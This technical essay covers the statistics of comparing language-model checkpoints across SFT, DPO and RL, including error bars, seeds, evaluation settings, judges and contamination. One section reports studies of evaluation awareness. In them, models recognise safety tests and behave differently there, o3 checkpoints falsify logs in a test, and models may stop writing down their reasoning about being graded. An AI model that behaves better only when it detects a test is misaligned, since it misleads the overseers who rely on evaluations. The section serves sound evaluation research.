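The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a large imaginary pool, so that each repetition would use new ones. For n independent questions with scores s,

SE = √( Var(s) / n ).

If every answer is either right or wrong, Var(s) is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time.

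If two checkpoints took different tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Usually they take the same test, and then it is better to compute the difference d on each question first:

SE = √( Var(d) / n ), with Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if both checkpoints tend to get the same questions wrong, which is very likely when one was trained from the other. Subtracting it reduces the standard error.

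Suppose an SFT checkpoint solves 60 of 100 questions and the DPO checkpoint trained from it solves 68. The formula for separate tests gives a standard error of 6.8 points, so the gain of 8 points is only 1.2 standard errors. Now suppose the DPO checkpoint solved 10 questions that the SFT checkpoint failed, and failed 2 that the SFT checkpoint solved. The variance of d is then 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.114, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the gain is 2.4 standard errors. If the DPO checkpoint had instead gained 24 questions and lost 16, the scores would still be 60 and 68, but the standard error would be 6.3 points and the gain could easily be due to chance.

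Readers can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score, which is 4.9 points here. It may be smaller for two neighbouring checkpoints, if their answers agree more closely than those of a typical pair.

Pairing works best together with several answers per question. Wang gives the difference that two typical models with scores near 50% need for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

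| Analysis | One answer per question | Many answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Another of Wang's examples compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5.

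A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, because even a tiny difference can become significant with enough answers. If one model solves each question with a probability of 60% and another with 61%, enough sampling will show that the second is better, though few users would notice.

Having too few questions is the more common problem. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, even if the models' answers don't vary randomly between attempts. With 198 questions, the smallest difference that can be detected 80% of the time is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

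Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, for example, contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language often fails it in others. When Miller took this into account, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage.

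Miller argues against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, for example, the model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per question can't reduce that variance.

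### Thirty questions with 32 answers each

For a model that scores 70% on the 30 questions of one year's AIME, answering each question once, the standard error is √(0.7 · 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points. If the score is an average over several answers per question, the standard error is at most this large.

To see what averaging does, let x be the model's chance of solving a particular question. The variance then has two parts:

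p(1 − p) = Var(x) + average of x(1 − x).

The first part, Var(x), comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging K answers per question divides only the second part by K. Suppose that, out of 30 questions, the model always solves 15, solves 12 half the time and never solves 3. Var(x) is then 0.11 and the second part is 0.10. Averaging 32 answers per question reduces the second part to 0.003, and the standard error falls from 8.4 points to 6.1. A developer who repeats the whole 32-answer evaluation on the same questions will see a standard deviation of only 1.0 point between runs, and could easily mistake this for the full uncertainty.

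The same problem affects the 5.1 points that the 7B Think model gained on the 2025 AIME during DPO. Each score is an average over three runs with 32 answers per question, so random variation between answers adds little noise. But 5.1 points is only about one and a half of the test's 30 questions. If the chance of success rose by 5 points on every question, another year's AIME would probably show a similar gain. If it rose by 77 points on two questions and didn't change on the rest, the paired standard error would be 3.5 points, and the gain might not appear on another test.

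Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each, with one answer per question. On the 2024 AIME, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several models that other groups had made by applying RL to a 1.5B DeepSeek model. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. In the retest, averaged over ten runs, the starting model scored 28.7 on the 2024 AIME and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. Of the retested models, they found a robust improvement across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0 on the 2024 AIME.

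They may have been too strict in counting another model, STILL-3, among those without a significant improvement. It scored 34.7%, 6 points above the starting model. Single runs of the two models had standard deviations of 5.5 and 4.8 points, but averages over ten runs are more precise, and the standard error of the gain is about 2.3 points. The gain on these 30 questions is therefore probably real. On the 2025 AIME the gain was only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6, so there is little sign of a general improvement in mathematics. Repeated runs also measure only part of the uncertainty in a score. The starting model's standard deviation across runs was 4.8 points, while the full standard error of a 28.7% score with one answer per question is 8.3 points, so the variation between runs accounted for only about a third of the variance.

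Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters. The average scores on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for a 7B model. Sampling luck probably explains part of this. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points even on identical clusters. A systematic effect of hardware is plausible, but these figures overstate it. The simplest precaution is to test both checkpoints on the same machines with the same software.

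### Run-to-run variation in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much their benchmark scores vary between runs by evaluating 14 models three times each and averaging the standard deviations. The table adds the smallest difference between two checkpoints that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Needed with one run each | Needed with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
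| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These thresholds hold for the existing questions and checkpoints. They are averages over models, so a particular checkpoint may vary more. The thresholds differ between benchmarks partly because each LiveCodeBench score averages ten answers per question, while each GPQA score uses only one.

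Most of the larger changes between the released checkpoints are well above the noise threshold. For instance, the 7B Think model gained 12.3 points on IFEval during RL. Its 0.1-point gain on LiveCodeBench in the same stage is indistinguishable from zero, and its 2.4-point loss on GPQA is right at the threshold.

Two single runs of one checkpoint would differ by at least 1.7 points on IFEval about 17% of the time. The two scores for the Think 32B DPO checkpoint, 80.6 in the main results and 82.3 in the separate summary, may therefore come from separate evaluations. The model's loss during DPO is significant for single runs by the main results (3.3 points) but not by the summary (1.4 points).

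In the two-by-two experiment with DPO and RLVR, GPQA had the largest positive interaction, at +4.7 points. An interaction combines four scores, so their variances add. If each score comes from a single run, the standard deviation of the interaction is √4 · 1.48 = 3.0 points, and +4.7 is 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Ettinger and colleagues say that the evaluations are single runs, but the scores for the SFT and DPO checkpoints exactly match the three-run averages in their main results. If those two scores are averages of three runs, the standard deviation is 1.48 · √(1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 2.4 points, and the interaction is 1.9 standard deviations from zero. The interaction isn't significant in either case.

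LiveCodeBench is much less noisy. Its interaction of −4.6 points is about eight standard deviations from zero, even if all four scores are single runs, so the four checkpoints do show this pattern on the existing questions. We don't know whether DPO and RLVR would produce it again, because the team trained each model only once.

### Repeating the training run

The training seed matters for claims about what DPO with these data generally does, or about which of two recipes is better, but not for what one DPO stage did to one SFT checkpoint. A significant difference on the test questions shows that two checkpoints differ, but it doesn't show that one recipe is better, because two runs of the same recipe can also produce significantly different checkpoints. Wang found more such differences on one question-answering benchmark than chance would produce.

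Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training datasets. They then repeated one SFT run three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial values of some added weights. The scores on 1,000 Greek questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The temperature was zero, so sampling did not cause the variation. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had tried to explain. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they had the resources to run.

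The model from the weak run omitted the requested answer line in 41% of cases, against 10% and 3% for the other two, but all three models almost always reasoned in Greek. A single training run can therefore be enough to establish a large change in behavior, even when it is too little to detect a small change in accuracy.

Several studies of RL found much smaller variation. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine learning systems, describes three RL runs of a 35B model from the same SFT checkpoint. They reached success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. This includes only variation from the RL stage, and repeating SFT as well could add to it. In the programming experiments of *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation over three RL runs was at most about 0.5 points for a 32B model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7B model.

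The LiveCodeBench interaction of −4.6 is still three standard deviations from zero if RL runs for the 7B Think model also vary by about 1 point, but only 1.6 standard deviations if they vary by 2 points.

Some recipes fail outright on some seeds. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports four GRPO runs of a 3B model on an arithmetic puzzle. Two collapsed to 7.7% accuracy, and the other two reached between 43% and 47%. The average, 26.4%, is far from all four results, so a standard error, which assumes that results cluster around their average, would be misleading.

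Measured values vary with the seed too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of post-training stages on three models, each with three seeds. For a score measuring agreement with the Democratic Party's positions, the typical standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. DPO generally made the results less dependent on the seed, but this effect didn't always persist after later GRPO training.

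Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value, so the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low. In *PRIOR* (2026), RL from one SFT checkpoint of a vision model averaged 69.6% over three seeds (standard deviation 0.19 points), and RL from a differently trained SFT checkpoint averaged 67.5% (1.08 points). The difference is 3.3 standard errors, but the threshold in a t-test, which accounts for the small number of runs, is about 4. The first checkpoint led in all three runs, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

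Pairing helps here too, if both methods use the same seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on a 1.5B model. Across three seeds, the two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points. If the scores varied independently, the difference between the methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The actual differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The shared seeds seem to have raised or lowered both methods' scores together.

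The choice of seed can also determine which method scores higher. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on AIME problems. At pass@1, the modified version led by 1.0 point with seed 42, which was used for the main experiment, but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two seeds. Its lead at pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, is much better supported because it was between 2.3 and 4.4 points with all three seeds.

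If runs with different seeds give identical results, the seed may not be taking effect. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a bug kept the seed from reaching the code that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds produced identical weights. With the bug fixed, two DPO runs of a 3B model scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

### Twenty benchmarks at once

The 5% threshold applies to one comparison that the researcher chose in advance. The main table for the Olmo 3 Instruct models lists 20 benchmarks. If a stage had no effect and the 20 results were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The released scores contain 148 changes from DPO and RL across all four model lines, and about seven of these would look significant by chance even if neither stage had any effect.

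The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 benchmarks, each difference must be significant at the 0.25% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. With single runs, the difference needed on GPQA rises from 4.1 to 6.3 points, and on MMLU from 0.6 to 0.9. The GPQA interaction looks even weaker by this standard, because it was the most striking positive interaction among ten benchmarks. The same kind of selection inflates the score of a checkpoint that a developer picked because it scored best.

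A strict correction can also miss a small effect that appears on every benchmark. Wang therefore suggests dividing each difference by its standard error, adding up the results and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If five benchmarks each improve by one standard error, no single improvement is significant, but the combined value is 5/√5 = 2.2, which is significant.

Averaging over benchmarks chosen in advance also avoids the problem, because it leaves a single comparison. For the ten benchmarks in the DPO and RLVR experiment, the Olmo 3 deviations imply that the average of single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, if AIME 2025 varies as much as AIME 2024. Nearly half of that variance comes from GPQA. The 2.6-point gain from DPO is far larger than this standard deviation. The average interaction of −0.4 points has a standard deviation of about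 0.4, so it could just as well be zero.

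## Which evaluation settings can look like an effect of training?

Almost any evaluation setting can look like an effect of training, including the prompt template, the sampling temperature, the token limit, the program that extracts the answer, and the model that judges it. Training changes how a checkpoint responds to these settings, so its score can change even if it has become no better at the task. Repeating the test with the same settings doesn't help, because they bias every run in the same direction.

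Ettinger and colleagues found a large example of this with Rnj-1, a model from Essential AI. It scored 16.1 on the 2025 AIME in their tests, while Essential AI reports 43.3. Rnj-1 tends to answer with a program even on chat tasks, and the Olmo test set-up doesn't run programs on those tasks. The team tried the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) that Essential AI recommends to stop this, but the gap remained. The 27-point gap is larger than the combined gain from DPO and RL on the 7B Instruct model.

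### The answer format

A scoring program usually finds the answer by searching the text for a pattern, such as a number in a box. The score is therefore

share of answers with an extractable result × share of those results that are correct.

Suppose a checkpoint solves 60% of the problems but writes its answer in the expected format only half the time. If correctness and formatting are independent, it scores 30%. If a later training stage raises the share of correctly formatted answers to 95%, the score rises to 57%, even though the new checkpoint solves no more problems.

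The Olmo team saw an extreme version of this while testing data for midtraining. They briefly trained models on the Tülu 3 SFT data with and without special tokens, the vocabulary entries that mark where a chat turn begins and ends. The model trained without special tokens scored 49.43 on GSM8K, and the one trained with them scored 0. A third model, trained with the same chat template in ordinary text, scored 46.02, so the template itself did little harm. On CruxEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the three models scored 32.89, 18.91 and 29.65.

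The models had never seen the special tokens in pretraining, and after this brief training they kept writing them into their answers. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to failed answer extraction. A later stage that only stopped the model from writing these tokens would appear to raise its GSM8K score from 0 to almost 50.

To detect such a problem, researchers can count the answers where the program extracted nothing, then score the same saved texts again with a more tolerant program. A tolerant program also makes mistakes. For example, one that takes the last number in the text will extract 24 from "17 rolls, which is 7 fewer than the original 24", so someone has to read a sample of the answers from both checkpoints. Extraction can also fail on the judge's output. On AlpacaEval, the judge's verdicts on K2-V2-Instruct, another open model, produced parsing errors, and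 the Olmo team left that score blank.

### One shared setting or the best setting for each checkpoint?

A chat template is the fixed text that a program puts around the user's message. Post-trained models have been trained on many thousands of examples that use their template, but a base model may never have been trained on it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that Qwen2.5 base models did about 60% better on mathematics problems without a template. The paper suggests that Alibaba may have pretrained them on questions followed directly by answers. It also found that a poorly matched template can destroy reasoning ability that RL then rebuilds.

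Suppose a developer tests a model before and after RL with two kinds of prompt:

| | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40 | 25 |
| After RL | 35 | 42 |

With the chat template, RL appears to add 17 points. With the plain prompt, it appears to cost 5. If each checkpoint gets the prompt that suits it, the gain is 2 points. Write Y(c, s) for the score of checkpoint c under setting s, and c′ for the checkpoint after training. The first two figures are Y(c′, s) − Y(c, s) for one shared setting s, and the third is

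max over s of Y(c′, s) − max over s of Y(c, s).

Comparing the checkpoints at a shared setting suits a developer who wants to replace one with the other in a product without changing the prompt. To find out whether training achieved something that a better prompt could not, a researcher should compare each checkpoint at its own best settings. For this comparison to be fair, the researcher has to try the same number of settings on each checkpoint and choose among them using questions outside the final test.

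Temperature works in a similar way. If a base model at T = 1 has a 0.1% chance at each token of drawing one that ruins the solution, it gets through a 1,000-token solution without such an error with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If training concentrates the probabilities so that the chance per token falls to 0.02%, that probability rises to 82%. A lower temperature might have prevented many of the base model's errors without any training. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7B Think model's probabilities were more concentrated after DPO than after SFT.

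Olmo 3 evaluates all post-trained models with the same settings: a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 32,768 tokens, no worked examples in the prompt, and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. The published differences between Olmo 3 checkpoints therefore apply to these settings. Testing both checkpoints in a comparison with every combination of two templates and three temperatures would show how much each difference depends on the template and temperature.

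### Weak baselines in papers on reinforcement learning

In 2025, several papers reported that RL improved a model's mathematics even with random rewards or no outside reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular RL papers, including some of these. They compared each paper's score for the model before RL with official figures for the Qwen models or with standardised tests by other groups. Most of the papers had substantially underreported the starting score. In quite a few cases, the model after RL scored lower than the original model did when tested correctly.

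The first paper they discuss, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on Math500. It reported a score of 49% for the model before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports 63.6%. The table compares the gains reported in *Spurious Rewards* with the gains that remain if the starting score is 64.3%.

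| What RL rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answers, with a single training problem | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The expected format | 16.4 | about 1 |

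More than half of every gain disappears. The gain from rewarding the format disappears almost entirely, which makes sense if a better prompt already gets the model to use that format. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique, puts the remaining improvement at roughly 5%. By this calculation, 5% is about right for random rewards but too low for correct rewards.

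The right-hand column is also flawed, because it subtracts a starting score measured in one test set-up from a final score measured in another. If the better set-up also raised the final scores by 15 points, the reported gains would be entirely correct. The true gains probably lie between the two columns. When a reader raised this objection, the critics agreed that someone should retest all the models in one set-up, but they knew of no released checkpoints from the papers. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their weights and every sampled answer.

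The summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes also lists the faults alleged in the other papers. One paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on Math500. According to the critique, the temperature was too low and the tests before and after RL differed. Another paper used RL to reward the model for confidence, but in the usual answer format for GSM8K, the starting model scores higher than the trained one.

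The critique shows that much of the reported effect of RL may consist of learning to work with the test's format, which a few worked examples in the prompt could also have achieved. It doesn't show that RL had no effect. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that false rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. That would fit with the gains being peculiar to the Qwen models, whose base versions also improved a lot without the template.

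### Longer answers and token limits

On hard mathematics problems, models usually do better when they write more, so a training stage that lengthens answers can raise the score without improving any single step of reasoning. When two candidates for the final Instruct checkpoints had the same average, Ettinger and colleagues gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help, to avoid favouring a model with overly long answers.

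A token limit can create a difference too. Suppose two checkpoints would each solve 70% of the problems with no limit on output length. The limit cuts off the SFT checkpoint on a fifth of the problems it would have solved, and the RL checkpoint on a twentieth. Their scores are then 56% and 66.5%, so RL appears to add more than 10 points. With a higher limit, the gain would shrink towards zero. The limit also favours some developers' models over others. The Olmo team notes that models such as K2-V2, whose developers allow 128,000 tokens, would probably score higher if given more than the team's limit of 32,768.

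The simplest check is to report how many answers hit the length limit. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a study of RL applied directly to base models, tracked this share during training, along with the average length of answers that ended on their own. For most models, fewer than 5% of answers hit the limit while the finished answers grew steadily longer, so the growth was real. Mistral-7B-v0.1 hit the limit far more often. According to the paper, unstable training can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the limit, which increases the average length without deeper reasoning.

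Researchers can also compare checkpoints at equal numbers of tokens. They can test both at several token limits and plot accuracy against the average number of tokens used, or they can give the checkpoint that writes shorter answers more attempts. Suppose one checkpoint solves 60% of the problems with 8,000 tokens per answer, and another solves 45% with 1,000. The second can write eight answers for the same number of tokens and submit the most common result. If that raises its accuracy to 57%, then 12 of the 15 percentage points between them came from using more tokens.

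### Model judges

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, as Ettinger and colleagues note, and DPO on pairs chosen by such judges can teach a model to write longer answers. A later checkpoint may then win more comparisons simply because its answers are longer. For the Instruct models, the team limited the difference in length within its chat pairs to 100 tokens.

Length-controlled win rates are meant to remove this advantage. AlpacaEval compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model and then fits a statistical model to the judge's choices. In simplified form, it is

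log-odds that the judge prefers the checkpoint's answer = q + b · tanh(d/s),

where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and b measures how strongly length sways the judge. The function tanh levels off, so very large differences don't count without limit. Everything else about the checkpoint and the prompt goes into q. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets d to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

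For example, let q be 0.2 and b be 0.6. If the checkpoint's answers are longer by s, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.76 = 0.66, which is a win rate of 66%. At equal length, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55%.

The AlpacaEval scores for Olmo 3 are length-controlled, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the 27.5 points that the 32B Instruct model gained during DPO. But the correction doesn't account for headings, lists or a confident tone, which can also sway a judge. And if a checkpoint's answers are nearly always much longer than the reference answers, the data contain few pairs of equal length, and the corrected score depends heavily on the formula used for the correction.

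Judges may also give higher scores to text that resembles their own or that of related models. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the SFT answers and ranked some of the preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 Instruct models, and AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval could therefore reflect what GPT models score highly, even where people would see no improvement.

A second judge from another developer can expose such a bias. If a GPT judge prefers the DPO checkpoint to the SFT checkpoint in 70% of comparisons and the other judge does so in 58%, the result depends on the judge. Human raters can then compare the two checkpoints' answers to 200 of the prompts. The win rate from their ratings would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to show which judge is closer to the human raters.

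### Checkpoints that recognise a test

Developers use safety benchmarks to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. If a later checkpoint more often recognizes that it is being tested, and is more likely to refuse harmful requests when it does, its safety score rises without a matching change in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured evaluation awareness at four stages of Olmo 3's training. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, three times. GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test, from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy). The table shows the share of answers rated above 0.

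| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Awareness rose during SFT in both models, and in the 32B model it rose again during RL. That second rise is more than two standard errors even if the three answers to each prompt count as one. The 7B model's small rise during RL could be chance. Nearly all the ratings above 0 after SFT were 1, which means weak or ambiguous signs.

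The rise from the base model to SFT may come partly from the evaluation settings. The base model answered directly, while the later checkpoints reasoned first and so had more chances to comment on the prompt. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the judge received at most the beginning of a long chain of reasoning.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for test awareness in the models' activations. They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair worded like a test and the other like ordinary use. The resulting direction separated benchmark prompts from real user requests in the base models, and did so better after SFT, but it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. A checkpoint's activations may therefore reflect signs of a test that its answers don't mention.

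*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports a larger increase within a single RL run. It examines checkpoints from the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The share of answers in which the model wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the trend, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, remarks about monitoring and grading became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites a similar rise during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

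A model that is more aware of being tested doesn't always behave better in the test. In another of the o3 tests, the model submits private answers to a survey and then has to give a safety board a copy. It reasoned more about oversight as RL progressed, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem shifted the activations of several reasoning models to change their test awareness directly. They point out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the situation is a test without real consequences, so recognising a test can lower a safety score as well as raise it.

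*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning in which the model remarked on being tested and had the model continue it both with the remark in place and from a copy cut off before it. Comparing answers that mention a test with answers that don't is misleading, because blatantly harmful prompts may provoke both the remark and the refusal. Among continuations that didn't bring up a test again, a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points. A remark about a capabilities test raised them by 0.77 points, which was not significant. Selecting continuations this way can introduce some bias, since a model that has mentioned a test and moved on differs from one that never mentioned it.

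An effect of this size would explain little of the safety gain in Olmo 3. The safety score of Think 32B rose by 14.8 points between steps 750 and 2,300 of RL. If a remark about a safety test adds 4 points to the refusal rate, the rate would rise by only 4 points even if such remarks went from appearing in no answers to appearing in all of them. However, the effect in Olmo may be larger, and the calculation leaves out cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so.

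Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that recognising a test without saying so can affect a model's behaviour. They trained models to add type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, more often in test-like situations than in ordinary use. Then they resampled the reasoning until no detectable remark about a test remained. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like situations, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65 points more often.

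This makes some improvements hard to interpret. Between the end of o3's capability training and the released model, misaligned actions in the log test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for its own sake or stopped writing down its reasoning about being graded.

A more direct check is to write each request in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark item and one that looks like an ordinary user's message, and give both to each checkpoint. If refusals rise from 70% to 85% on the benchmark versions but only from 68% to 75% on the ordinary ones, 8 of the 15 points are specific to the test. The request itself has to be the same in both versions, and the estimate will be too low if the later checkpoint also recognises the ordinary versions as a test.

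## What in a checkpoint's history can distort the comparison?

Even a careful test of two checkpoints can mislead because of how they were trained and selected. One checkpoint may have been trained on the test questions. The earlier checkpoint may already have learned part of what the later stage is meant to add. Developers tend to release the candidate that scored best, and they give some stages far more compute and tuning than others.

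### Leaked test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in training data. If the SFT data is contaminated, memorised answers look like a gain from SFT. Contamination in the pretraining data affects every later checkpoint, but its effect may not cancel out in a comparison, because a later stage can make the model more likely to produce answers that the base model had only partly memorised.

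Developers usually look for leaks by matching n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. For the post-training data of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test question's 8-grams.

The question "A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more. How many rolls are there now?" has 17 tokens and ten 8-grams if each word or number counts as one token. A copy in which the baker starts with 30 rolls still matches six of the ten, so the filter removes it. But if the baker sells 12 rolls instead of 15, the changed number falls within seven of the 8-grams, so only three match and the copy stays in the training data.

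The method also misses translations and paraphrases, and a question with fewer than eight tokens has no 8-gram to match. False alarms are common because stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols appear in many unrelated texts. To reduce them, the Olmo team ignored 8-grams made up mostly of single-character tokens, but this could cause the method to miss a copied formula.

Some training data give a model intensive practice in one benchmark's style without leaking any test questions. For midtraining, for example, the team generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. In a short trial, these data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points.

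The team used a separate tool to search the midtraining data for leaked benchmark material. It concentrated on this phase because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Copies may therefore remain in the trillions of pretraining tokens. Some sources contained entire test or validation sets, with the questions inserted into templates. To measure the effect, the team ran midtraining on 100 billion tokens twice, with and without the leaked material. Scores on MATH and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, were substantially higher with the leaks.

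GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model scored better on it without the leaked data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test questions. The fall in the DROP score isn't a clean measure of memorisation either, because the team removed more than 60,000 legitimate DROP training examples along with the leaked answers.

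### When random rewards improve a model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on Math500 after 300 steps of GRPO with random rewards, about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding only certain wrong answers produced a larger gain than random rewards did.

The real improvements are probably smaller because of the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticised. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when RL rewarded wrong answers, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse.

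Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. The team then produced the same behavior without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

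| Model | Answers with Python | Math500 score | Score with the forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 36.8 | 15.2 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the forced opening brings the score to almost exactly the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured for the untrained model. The last three models in the table do worse when they use Python, so encouraging it lowers their scores.

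In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the reason random rewards can encourage a habit. Without clipping, the random pushes should cancel out, because the average advantage of every answer is zero. Clipping limits downward pushes on every token, but upward pushes only on rarer ones, because a token that is already very likely can't reach the upper limit. Over many updates, training therefore favours what the model already tends to do. With clipping switched off, random rewards brought no reliable gain, though single runs could rise or fall a lot by chance.

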